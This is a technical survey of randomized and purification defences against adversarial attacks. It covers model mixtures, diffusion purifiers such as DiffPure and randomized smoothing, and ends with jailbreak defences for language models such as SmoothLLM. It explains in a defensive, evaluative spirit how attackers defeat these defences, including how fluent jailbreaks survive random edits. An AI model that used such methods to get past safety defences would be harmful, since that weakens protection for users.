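Suppose a defender has two models and an attacker has two attacks, each built for one of them. These attack success rates are invented:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 90% |

If the defender always uses model 1, the attacker uses attack A and succeeds 90% of the time. Switching permanently to model 2 doesn't help, because the attacker switches to attack B. But if the defender tosses a coin to choose the model for each input, either attack succeeds only 50% of the time, even if the attacker knows about the coin. Game theorists call a random choice with set probabilities a mixed strategy.

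Suppose the attacker also has a third attack, C, which looks for inputs that fool both models and succeeds 70% of the time against each. The coin makes no difference to attack C, so the attacker succeeds 70% of the time. Mixing is still better than using one model, but it would have no benefit if attack C succeeded 90% of the time. The benefit depends on how much worse the attacker does when a single input has to work against both models.

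*Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) explains that randomness helps only when somebody chooses the inputs to be difficult. On ordinary inputs, choosing a model at random gives the models' average performance, and the best model does at least as well as that average.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, applied game theory to image classifiers. In their game, the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering images, which might represent computing time or the risk of detection. They proved that no fixed classifier and fixed attack are each the best reply to the other, so whichever side moves last can always improve. They also proved that a defender can improve on any fixed classifier by choosing randomly, in the right proportions, between it and a second one designed to withstand the best attack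 on the first.

A small example shows how a random mixture of classifiers can beat adversarial training. Against an ordinary classifier, 8 attacks succeed. Adversarial training moves the boundary between the classes, which blocks 5 of them but exposes 4 new ones, leaving 7. With a half-and-half mixture, 2 of the old attacks always work, while the other 6 and 3 new ones work half the time, for an average of 6.5.

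### When mixing helps a classifier

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) later made the condition precise in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. They compare two quantities for each image. The first is the share of models, weighted by how often the defender draws them, that an attacker can fool using a different change for each. The second is the largest share that a single change can fool. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a children's game in which one player tries to match the other's coin. Under attack, the mixture's error rate equals the average error rate of its members minus the average gap.

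A mixture has to beat its best member, though, and beating the average is easier. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when a mixture of two models does so. Let η₁ and η₂ be the models' error rates under attack, and let g be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either model but never both with the same change. Mixing helps if and only if g is greater than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best mixture is then always a fair coin toss, with an error rate of

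½(η₁ + η₂ − g)

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example in which no classifier that separates the classes with a straight line has an error rate below 1/3 under attack. Two such classifiers reach 1/3, and on a sixth of the data the attacker can fool either one but not both at once. Choosing between them by coin toss lowers the error rate to 1/4.

At best, mixing two models halves the error rate under attack, and mixing k equally robust models divides it by k. The real gain is usually much smaller because attacks transfer between models.

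For problems with two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that any randomized classifier has a fixed counterpart that is at least as robust. To build it, the defender works out how likely the randomized classifier is to answer "yes" and answers "yes" whenever that probability is above some threshold. Choosing the threshold at random would reproduce the randomized classifier, so at least one threshold must do as well as the average. The result doesn't hold with more than two classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs data on which randomizing significantly lowers the best achievable error rate.

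Another way to remove the randomness is to draw many models in advance and take their majority vote on every input. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that the resulting fixed classifier is very likely to have robustness close to the original's. A fixed classifier also treats the same input the same way each time, which matters because regulations may limit random decisions in some fields, as *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) points out. But voting requires running every model rather than just one, so randomness can at least save computation.

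### Attacking the average

An attacker who can't predict the draw can still look for an input that works on most draws. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. The attacker runs a private copy of the system, makes m random draws r₁ to rₘ, and averages the gradients before each step:

x′ ← x′ + α · sign((1/m) Σⱼ ∇J(f(x′, rⱼ), y))

Here x′ is the altered image, y its correct label, f the randomized classifier, J its error and α the size of the step. The parts of the gradient that depend on a particular draw tend to cancel, leaving the parts that most draws share. Athalye and colleagues used this method to defeat random resizing and padding. In the payoff table's terms, the method searches for attack C.

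Averaging over m draws takes m times as much computation, but attackers don't always need to average. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked five defences that earlier attackers had broken by averaging. They used only one draw per step and still succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. Against random resizing and padding, they computed 200 gradients per image, compared with 30,000 in the earlier attack.

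A single draw per step was enough because the attack takes many small steps, each with a different draw, and so averages over draws across steps. Averaging within each step began to help only when Gao and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation as large as half the full range of pixel values. With a budget of 1,000 gradients, attacks aiming for a particular wrong label succeeded 40.3% of the time using 100 steps of ten draws and 34.8% using 1,000 steps of one draw.

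Defenders who use heavy randomness to try to lower these success rates further also make the model less accurate on ordinary images. To correct this, they retrain it on randomized images until it gives the same answer whatever the random draw. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining removes the protection, because a draw that no longer affects the model's answers no longer hinders the attacker either.

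They show the effect in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a single number from one of two bell curves, centred on −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier goes by the number's sign. The defence adds a random number with an average of 1, which shifts the inputs as well as scattering them. If the added number also has a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move each input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

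| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Random number added | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Classifier adjusted to the shift | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Adjusted, with a vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

When every input is counted, the randomized classifier is right less often under attack than the undefended one. The last column shows the measure of robustness that Gao and colleagues use. The defence seems to help by that measure because the measure leaves out inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack, and the random number creates more of those. Adjusting the classifier and taking a vote restores clean accuracy, but the classifier is then exactly as robust as it was with no defence.

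The same trade-off appeared on photographs. Gao and colleagues put images through up to six random transformations from the Barrage of Random Transforms defence. Retraining the model on transformed images brought clean accuracy above 90%, but attack success rates rose to nearly 100%. With random noise, attacks aimed at a particular wrong label were almost impossible before retraining and much more successful afterwards.

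Gao and colleagues see more promise in choosing randomly among parts of a problem that the model can solve separately. A system that recognises spoken keywords, for example, might use a randomly chosen band of sound frequencies. If the model does well on each band and attacks on one band don't transfer to the others, the defender can be unpredictable without giving up accuracy.

### Randomized ensembles and a better-suited attack

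Pinot and colleagues used their theory to build a mixture of two networks. They trained the first adversarially and the second on images that fooled the first, then chose between them at random, using the second 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10, they reported 55% robust accuracy, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone, while clean accuracy was 80% rather than 83%. Their attack was adaptive and computed the exact average over the random choice, which was possible because there were only two networks.

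Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the networks' average error was the wrong target for an attack. Suppose one change to an image would fool the first network and a different change would fool the second. Either change would succeed whenever the defender drew the network it fools. But an attack on the average error follows a blend of the two networks' gradients, so it may produce a change that fools neither.

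Their attack, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defender draws most often. For each network, it looks for an adjustment that would fool that network and keeps the adjustment only if the mixture's average accuracy doesn't rise. They rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' defence with several network designs. With one design, the mixture had 61.1% robust accuracy against the average-error attack but only 40.7% against ARC. The first network alone had 45.7%, so adding the second had made the system weaker.

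Simple arithmetic could have shown that the 61.1% robust accuracy was too high. An attacker who ignored the second network could fool the first on 54.3% of images, and the defender randomly chose the first about 90% of the time. That attacker would succeed at least 49% of the time, so the mixture's robust accuracy couldn't be above about 51%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's theory, published a year later, explains the failure. An attacker could fool the second network on every image, so the two networks were too unequal for mixing to help. The apparent optimum of 90% and 10% should also have raised suspicion, because the best strategy for two models is either to pick each with equal probability or to always use the same one.

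Dbouk and Shanbhag also attacked a mixture of three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network was always fooled by images built to fool it, but kept about 87% accuracy on images built to fool one of the others. If no image could fool two networks at once, choosing a network at random would give about 67% accuracy under attack. Their ARC attack reduced accuracy to 14.9%. As with the combined detectors that He and colleagues beat, some inputs fooled several members even though attacks on one member rarely transferred to the others.

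Mixing does help a little when every member is robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained each new network on attacks against the mixture so far. With four or five networks, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.4 to 5.4 percentage points over a single adversarially trained network, with the largest gain from 42.0% to 47.4%. They tested these mixtures with a version of ARC, so the gain is more credible than the earlier one. A fixed ensemble of the same size gained about as much, but a mixture of four networks needed only a quarter of the ensemble's computation per image. However, most of the robustness came from adversarial training, and the defender had to train and store every network.

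### Retrying until a draw works

All these robust accuracies are averages over the draw, which suits an attacker who gets one attempt at each input. Many attackers can try again. If an input works on a share p of draws, the chance that it works at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2%, the attacker has a 51% chance of success after 35 attempts, 87% after 100 and 99% after 228. The attacker just submits the same input each time, which takes no skill or further search. Chatbots are often exposed to this even without a randomized defence, since they usually choose their words partly at random and the user can ask for another answer.

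Retrying the same input doesn't help against a fixed defence, because an input that fails once will keep failing. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) use this to argue, in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, that fixed versions of defences can be safer. Suppose a random classifier has a 90% chance of being right on each attempt at an image, and a fixed one is always right on 90% of images. They do equally well on the first attempt. After ten attempts at each image, the fixed classifier has been right every time on 90% of images, but the random one on only about 35%.

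Lucas and colleagues tested this with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. They collected 100,000 noisy classifications of each CIFAR-10 test image and used them to calculate how often repeated submissions would produce a mistake. They also made a fixed version that used the same noise every time, and it was more robust to repeated attempts for every number of copies they tried, including the 100 that the defence normally uses.

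With at least five noisy copies, smoothing was also about as robust to a gradient attack with fixed noise as with random noise, although fixing the noise might have made the attack easier. The same was true of a second defence, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it. DiffPure, which also adds noise and removes it, was the exception, with 88% robust accuracy using fresh noise and 67% using a single fixed pattern.

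Unpredictability can't explain DiffPure's robustness, because rotating through just three known noise patterns, which an attacker could prepare for, also gave 88%. Lucas and colleagues attribute most of the robustness to the cleaning. Changing patterns may also have disrupted an attack that wasn't designed for them, in which case the 88% would overstate DiffPure's robustness.

If the noise is fixed and an attacker knows what it is, smoothing loses its provable guarantee, even though the measured robustness hardly changed.

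Fixed defences are easier to test than randomized ones. Lucas and colleagues checked a grid of points in small slices of the space around each image and compared the results with those of a gradient search. For k-Winners-Take-All, a defence with sudden jumps in its output, the grid found errors near 95% of the images known to have one nearby, while a single gradient search found them near only 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. The larger gap for k-Winners-Take-All is a sign of masked gradients, and fresh randomness would make that gap harder to see.

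The retry argument has limits. It doesn't apply if the attacker gets only one attempt, or if the input works on no draws at all. It is also weaker when failures are costly. Suppose that after each failure there is a chance c that the defender shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

p / (p + (1 − p)c)

Suppose an attacker keeps trying until they succeed or are blocked, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting them blocked, they eventually succeed 67% of the time. This falls to 17% if the chance of being blocked is 10%, and to 4% if it is 50%. Randomization is therefore more useful when the defender can also detect and block repeated attempts, and a defender who can't has much less reason to use it.

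Defenders can also fix the random draw for each user, for instance by calculating it from the user's account and a secret key, so that repeating an input always gives the same result. This stops an attacker from retrying an input on one account until a draw favours them, but it also lets them study that account's draw. An attacker with a hundred accounts still gets a hundred draws.

### Noise and secrets

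Randomness protects computers in other settings, most obviously in cryptography. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and an attacker making a trillion guesses a second would need about five billion billion years to try half of them. Repeated guessing fails because only the exact value works, there are too many values to try, and a wrong guess eliminates only that one value.

The strength of a randomized defence depends heavily on the number of possible values, as address randomization shows. Attackers who exploit a memory error in a program often need to know where its code is stored, so operating systems place the code at a random location. A wrong guess then usually crashes the program. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked a version for 32-bit Linux that had only 16 random bits, or 65,536 possible locations.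 They broke into an Apache web server in an average of 216 seconds.

The server made this easier by replacing each crashed process with another that had the same layout, so the attacker could rule out each wrong guess and would need about 33,000 guesses on average. Choosing a new layout after every crash would only double that number, because each guess would again be among all 65,536 locations. Shacham and colleagues concluded that frequent changes of layout add at most one bit of security. Increasing the number of possible locations would help far more, since each extra bit of randomness in the layout doubles the expected number of guesses.

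The same scale can measure randomness in AI defences. If the attacker's best input works with probability p, the defence's random draw provides log₂(1/p) bits. The attacker is then as likely to succeed as someone guessing that many coin tosses correctly.

| Random choice | Chance that one attempt works | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | close to 100% | about 0 |
| One of five models, if an attacker can fool each of them but no two together | 20% | 2.3 |
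| Any defence that lets through 2% of attempts | 2% | 5.6 |
| Address randomization on 32-bit Linux | 1 in 65,536 | 16 |
| A 128-bit key | 1 in 2¹²⁸ | 128 |

Random resizing has many possible patterns but offers almost no protection, because one altered image works on nearly all of them and the attacker doesn't need to guess which will be used. The same is true of the rotations, noise and other transformations that Gao and colleagues tested, once the model has learned to ignore them. Unpredictability helps slightly more when the defence picks a model at random, since the attacker may have to guess which model will answer, but training 65,536 models that fail on different inputs is impractical.

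Noise can still slow an attacker who can only send queries and see the answers, because the attacker cannot easily tell whether the noise or a small change to the input moved the result. Mahmood and colleagues left query-only attacks out of their tests partly for this reason, citing earlier evidence that even slight noise may stop them. But Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker could work out which transformations a system uses and then average over them on a private copy of the system.

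Some AI defences do have a secret, such as hidden weights or the secret image transformations in Buffer Zones. There are far too many possible sets of weights to guess, but an attacker doesn't need the exact ones. A substitute model that only roughly imitates the original can still produce inputs that also fool the original, and each answer from the system helps the attacker improve the substitute. If an attacker has to reproduce them exactly, random identifiers that protect an AI agent's data are much closer to a cryptographic key, which is useless with even one wrong bit.

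## Cleaning inputs and voting over noisy copies

Random noise can also protect a model by drowning out an attacker's changes, and this might work even if the attacker knows what the noise will be. This assumes that a system can remove hostile content from an input without losing what matters. Purification means altering an input to remove hostile changes before the model processes it.

A purifier alters every input and passes it on, whereas a detector rejects suspicious inputs, so the user gets no answer to them. Purifying avoids having to decide which inputs are hostile, but it slightly damages the harmless ones too. Some operations can serve either purpose. Feature squeezing, for example, simplifies images much as a purifier would, but only to decide whether to reject the original.

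A purifier doesn't have to recover the original image exactly. If the altered panda comes out as a slightly different panda, the classifier can still label it correctly.

### From blurring to generative models

The simplest purifiers blur an image or compress it as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail. They take very little compute and work with any classifier. But an adaptive attacker can account for the purifier by searching for a change to the image that still fools the classifier after purification.

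To do this with gradients, the attacker has to work out how a change to the original image affects the error after cleaning. If D is the cleaner, f the classifier, J its error and y the correct label, the chain rule of calculus gives

∇ₓJ(f(D(x)), y) = D′(x)ᵀ · ∇_z J(f(z), y), where z = D(x)

The last part is the ordinary gradient at the cleaned image. D′(x) measures how much each value in the cleaned image changes with each value in the original. Some cleaners mask the gradient through this term. JPEG compression, for instance, rounds numbers, so a tiny change to the original usually leaves the cleaned image unchanged, and the gradient is zero.

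Attackers get around this by replacing D′(x) with something simpler. They usually treat the cleaner as if it left the image unchanged, as Athalye and colleagues did with PixelDefend. Researchers call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that it works well against blurring and JPEG compression because both barely change an ordinary image, so the approximation is close.

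Stronger blurring would make the approximation worse, but it would also remove detail that the classifier needs. Generative models, which learn to produce realistic images, seemed to avoid this problem because they can replace lost detail with plausible detail. The results depend heavily on the quality of the model. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared several on portraits, using a classifier that detects eyeglasses. Under a BPDA attack, robust accuracy ranged from 0% to 75% with the older kinds of generative model and was about 90% with the paper's own purifier, DiffPure.

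### How DiffPure works

DiffPure uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. In training, the network sees images with various amounts of random noise and learns to estimate the noise. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure starts the process partway through, with a noisy version of the image it has to clean:

x_t = √α · x + √(1−α) · ε

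Here x is the image that may have been attacked, ε is random noise, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Neither model needs extra training for the defence.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding more noise makes attacked images, as a group, harder to tell apart from clean ones. The same noise also erases the image's content, so the defender has to add enough to remove the attacker's pattern but not so much that the model might restore a panda as a different animal.

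On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues reported 89.02% accuracy on clean images and 70.64% when an attacker could change each colour value by about 3% of its range. The best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data scored 87.50% and 65.24%. If these figures had held up, a defence that left the classifier's weights unchanged would have beaten adversarial training on both measures.

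DiffPure also seemed to handle kinds of attack that adversarial training had not prepared a network for. One network adversarially trained against small changes to colour values had only 4.8% accuracy when the attacker instead shifted pixels slightly out of place. DiffPure kept accuracy at 55%. Its acknowledged weaknesses were that it was too slow for real-time use and could not handle changes to an image's colours.

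Researchers disagree about how much of DiffPure's robustness comes from cleaning. When Nie and colleagues restored images without adding fresh noise along the way, robust accuracy was only 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that such purifiers mainly use randomness to keep attackers from finding a good direction for their changes, and have little ability to remove those changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities* also found that cleaning rarely restored the classifier's response to the original image. These findings count against Lucas and colleagues' view that cleaning provides most of the robustness.

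### Attacking through the diffusion model

Diffusion purifiers are harder to attack than simple ones. They change even ordinary images noticeably, so an attack that assumes the purifier does nothing follows a poor gradient. Computing the true gradient means working backwards through dozens of runs of a large network, and storing every intermediate result takes more memory than most researchers have. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that the gradient can vanish or explode, and that the noise makes it unreliable.

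Attackers have tried three ways of saving memory:

- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. In theory the answer is exact, but in practice numerical errors can spoil it.
- A surrogate process removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so the whole calculation fits in memory.
- Checkpointing stores only the image at each step and recalculates everything else when needed. It gives the exact gradient but takes longer.

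*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compared these gradients on the same defence. DiffPure had 81.45% robust accuracy against BPDA and 74.38% against an attack using the adjoint method, but only 46.84% against the same attack with a surrogate process. Two other purifiers fell further, one from 75.59% against BPDA to 24.06% and the other from 47.18% to 0%. Since BPDA had been the standard test for purifiers, many published figures were probably much too high.

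*ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure with the full gradient and found 45.83% robust accuracy, close to Lee and Kim's figure. That is well below the 65.24% achieved by the adversarially trained network that DiffPure had seemed to beat.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) then found faults in the earlier attempts at checkpointing. In some attempts, rounding errors could make the backward calculation run the network at slightly different noise levels from the forward one. With these faults corrected, DiffPure kept 48.05% accuracy when the test cleaned each finished adversarial image once.

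To allow for repeated attempts, Kassis and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if any of ten cleanings led to an error, checking at every step of the search. Robust accuracy fell to 17.19%, compared with 39.45% when the defender instead took a majority vote over ten cleaned copies. Voting helps, but it multiplies the computation needed for a defence that was already slow.

Their last attack capped a score that estimates how different two images look to people, rather than the change to each colour value. This allowed larger changes, which the attack spread smoothly over neighbouring pixels. Broad, smooth changes survive the noise that easily hides sharp changes to single pixels. Even with a majority vote over 128 cleaned copies, DiffPure kept only about 3% accuracy.

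| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, adjoint method | 71% |
| Lee and Kim, BPDA | 81% |
| Lee and Kim, surrogate process | 47% |
| *ADBM*, full gradient | 46% |
| Kassis and colleagues, full gradient, one cleaning | 48% |
| Kassis and colleagues, full gradient, any of ten cleanings may fail | 17% |
| Kassis and colleagues, full gradient, majority of ten | 39% |
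| Kassis and colleagues, smooth changes, majority of 128 | 3% |

The tests used slightly different classifiers and samples of a few hundred images, so small differences in the results mean little. The 3% figure is not directly comparable with the rest because the attacker had a different limit, but it is still evidence against the hope that purifiers can handle any kind of attack.

Kassis and colleagues explain these failures by noting that the diffusion model is itself a neural network, so adding it gives the attacker another vulnerable network to work on. The argument for purification assumes that the diffusion model outputs something close to a natural image whatever the input. But an attacker with accurate gradients can steer the model into producing an image that the classifier gets wrong, without having to sneak a pattern past it.

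MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Standard software ignores the gradient through that guidance unless someone switches it on, so the designers' attack had almost no gradient to follow, and they reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues computed the missing gradient and cut robust accuracy to 25.78% under a majority vote.

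Newer purifiers again have high reported robust accuracy. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) repeatedly adjusts an image towards what a diffusion model restores at several noise levels. High noise gives a robust outline, and low noise brings back detail. The basic version had 88.27% robust accuracy in the main test, which approximated the gradient, and 71.09% in a stricter test on 128 images, which computed the gradient through the whole process. A version with an additional model, trained on adversarial examples, had 87.50% in the stricter test and 90.10% against the smooth attack, though on only 64 images.

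These results would beat adversarial training if they held up, but they come from the designers' own attacks, as did the first results for DiffPure and MimicDiffusion. The 17-point drop in the basic version also suggests that the choice of attack still matters a lot. The length of the attack matters too. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on shopping pages for AI agents, using exact gradients averaged over the noise. Running the attack for longer on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 percentage points.

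### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids this cycle of claimed and broken defenses because it comes with a proof that no attack within a certain limit can succeed. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

The defender starts with any classifier, called the base classifier, and adds random noise to every colour value of the image. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. After classifying many such copies, the system returns the most common answer, or no answer if the vote is too close. An attacker cannot change the majority answer by altering the image by less than

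R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The symbols have these meanings:

- R is the certified radius. It limits the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.
- pA is the probability that the base classifier gives the most common answer, A, on a noisy copy.
- pB is the probability that it gives the runner-up, B.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1.28 for 90% and about 2.33 for 99%.

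Defenders usually assume the worst case by setting pB, the runner-up's probability, to 1 − pA. The formula then becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 90%, the radius is 0.64.

The proof works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the image. If an attacker changes the image, the whole cloud moves by the size of the change. When the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote cannot change greatly. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case, in which the base classifier separates A from everything else with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. A change of size d then lowers A's share of the vote from pA to

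Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

where Φ converts positions on the bell curve back into probabilities. In the example, a change of size 0.3 could lower A's share from 90% to 75% at worst, so A would still win. At 0.64 its share could reach 50%, and the guarantee ends. Nothing in the argument depends on how the base classifier works or how the attacker searches, so masked gradients cannot inflate the result.

### What a certificate costs

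Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess which answer is A. They then classify a much larger batch and calculate a lower limit for pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. If all n copies in that batch get the same answer, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, that gives these radii:

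| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower limit for pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |

Going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 takes a hundred times as much computation but increases the radius by only about 50%. This is the best case, in which all the copies agree, and any disagreement lowers the radius.

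Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify the 50,000 images of the usual test set at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports almost ten times faster certification by calculating part of the noise's effect instead of sampling it.

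A defender who wants only the majority answer, not the radius, needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per image, but it gave no answer on 12% of ordinary images. An attacker could raise that share by pushing votes close to a tie, since the guarantee rules out wrong answers but not refusals.

Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy, because noise hides detail. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had 67% clean accuracy and was both right and provably stable at radius 0.5 on 49% of images, a measure called certified accuracy. Reaching a radius of 3 took σ = 1, which cut clean accuracy to 44%, and certified accuracy at that radius was 12%. Their version of smoothing also changed the model's weights, because they had to train the base classifier on noisy images, which ordinary classifiers handle badly.

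### Certified robustness from ready-made parts

Putting a purifier in front of an ordinary classifier removes the need for that training. The purifier cleans each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. The guarantee still holds because the proof allows any base classifier, including a purifier and a classifier joined together.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, built such a system from a public diffusion model and a public image classifier without training either. Their only adjustment was to match the smoothing noise to a noise level the diffusion model had been trained on. For each σ, they found the level at which (1−α)/α = σ² and scaled the noisy image by √α.

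They also ran the diffusion model only once per copy, whereas DiffPure runs it many times. Repeated steps produce sharper images, but some of the detail is made up and the subject can turn into something else. A single step produces a blurrier image that is closer to the original, and classifiers recognised it more often.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, the system compared with the best earlier defences as follows. Each row uses the σ that worked best for that radius:

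| Certified radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.5 | 77.1% | 38.1% | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | 60.0% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | 60.0% | 13.1% | 23.4% |

This is the closest any of these researchers has come to provable robustness without changing the classifier's weights. The classifier alone had 88.6% clean accuracy, and the defence lowered that by about six percentage points at radius 0.5. Most of the earlier defences in the last column involved special training. The ready-made parts did better than those defences at small radii but worse at large ones, probably because the diffusion model adds more false detail when it has to remove more noise.

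Some of the gain came from using classifiers trained on far more images than those in most of the earlier defences. When Carlini and colleagues used a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy on that dataset at radius 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%, below the best earlier defences. A defender can still benefit from the extra data by using a classifier that someone else has trained.

The system also takes a lot of computation to run. On CIFAR-10's tiny images, it processed 825 noisy copies a second on a powerful graphics processor, so the 100,000 copies for one certificate took about two minutes. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image. If that applies to each noisy copy, the 10,000 copies for one certificate would take about four hours on one processor.

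Some later improvements again come from training the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) point out that the cleaned image equals the original plus σ times the diffusion model's error in estimating the noise. The classifier had not been trained on images with such errors, so they trained it on the ones that most disrupted its predictions. They report the highest certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of handwritten digits. Carlini and colleagues had already raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 63.0% to 65.5% by training the classifier on cleaned images.

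### What the certificate leaves out

A radius of 0.5 is small. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has about 150,000 colour values, so a change of size 0.5, spread evenly, alters each value by a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit file. The panda pattern alters every value by about one step, which gives it a total size of about 1.5. Carlini and colleagues' system could guarantee the right answer against a change of that size on only 38% of images.

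The certificate guarantees nothing beyond its radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote shares alone cannot support a guarantee for any larger region, so a defender who wants one must know more about the classifier. Many changes that people barely notice fall far outside the radius. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can alter thousands of values, and Kassis and colleagues point out that attacks can exceed certified radii and still be invisible. An attacker who can submit any picture also doesn't have to stay near an ordinary one.

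A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same. If the system mistakes a panda for a gibbon before any attack, it may certify "gibbon".

### Cleaning text

Designers of language model defences have borrowed both ideas. One method uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before it reaches the main model, in the hope of removing anything hostile. Another randomly alters several copies of the prompt and takes a vote over the model's responses to them.

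Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) developed the voting method in *SmoothLLM*. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the model on every copy. It then checks whether each response complies with a harmful request and returns one that matches the majority. The method relies on their finding that the jailbreaks of the time were fragile. Many came from automated searches that added a string of apparently meaningless characters to a request, and changing a few of those characters often made the attack fail.

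Adding noise could work because it can break a jailbreak while leaving a harmless prompt understandable. Suppose the defence changes each character with a probability of 10%, and a jailbreak fails if any character of its added string changes. A 20-character string then survives intact in 12% of copies, and a 100-character string in about 0.003%. Harmless prompts do much better because a language model can usually understand a sentence with some wrong letters.

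Robey and colleagues report that the defence made four kinds of automated jailbreak succeed less often, even when they adapted one of them to it, and slightly reduced performance on ordinary prompts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives success rates near zero for two of the four.

Fluent jailbreaks, such as those that tell a story or give a false reason for a request, work through their meaning rather than their exact characters. The model understands a misspelled story as well as a misspelled question. The better a model copes with damaged prompts, the less the defence harms ordinary users, but the more reliably the model follows damaged attacks. Gao and colleagues found the same problem when they trained image classifiers to ignore random transformations.

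Voting can even help such an attacker, because it raises the success rate of a jailbreak that already works on most damaged copies. With nine copies, a jailbreak that works on 90% of damaged copies wins the vote about 99.9% of the time, while one that works on 10% wins about 0.1% of the time. The similar voting wrapper that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did little against an attack built from ordinary sentences.

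*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) tries to cover fluent attacks as well, by voting over copies that keep the prompt's meaning but change its form. This could stop a jailbreak that depends on a particular phrasing. But a faithful rewrite preserves a jailbreak that depends on meaning, and a rewrite loose enough to remove it may also lose what an honest user wanted. The rewriter is usually a language model, so an attacker can try to manipulate it, as attackers do with the diffusion model in an image purifier.

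Certificates don't solve this problem either. A certificate for text might cover any change of up to ten characters, but an attacker who writes the whole prompt isn't limited to small edits of an existing one.

Purification makes the most sense when there is a clean original to restore. An attacked photograph was once an ordinary one, so purification can be used to recover something close to it. A jailbreak or a hostile email usually has no clean original, because the attacker wrote all of it.

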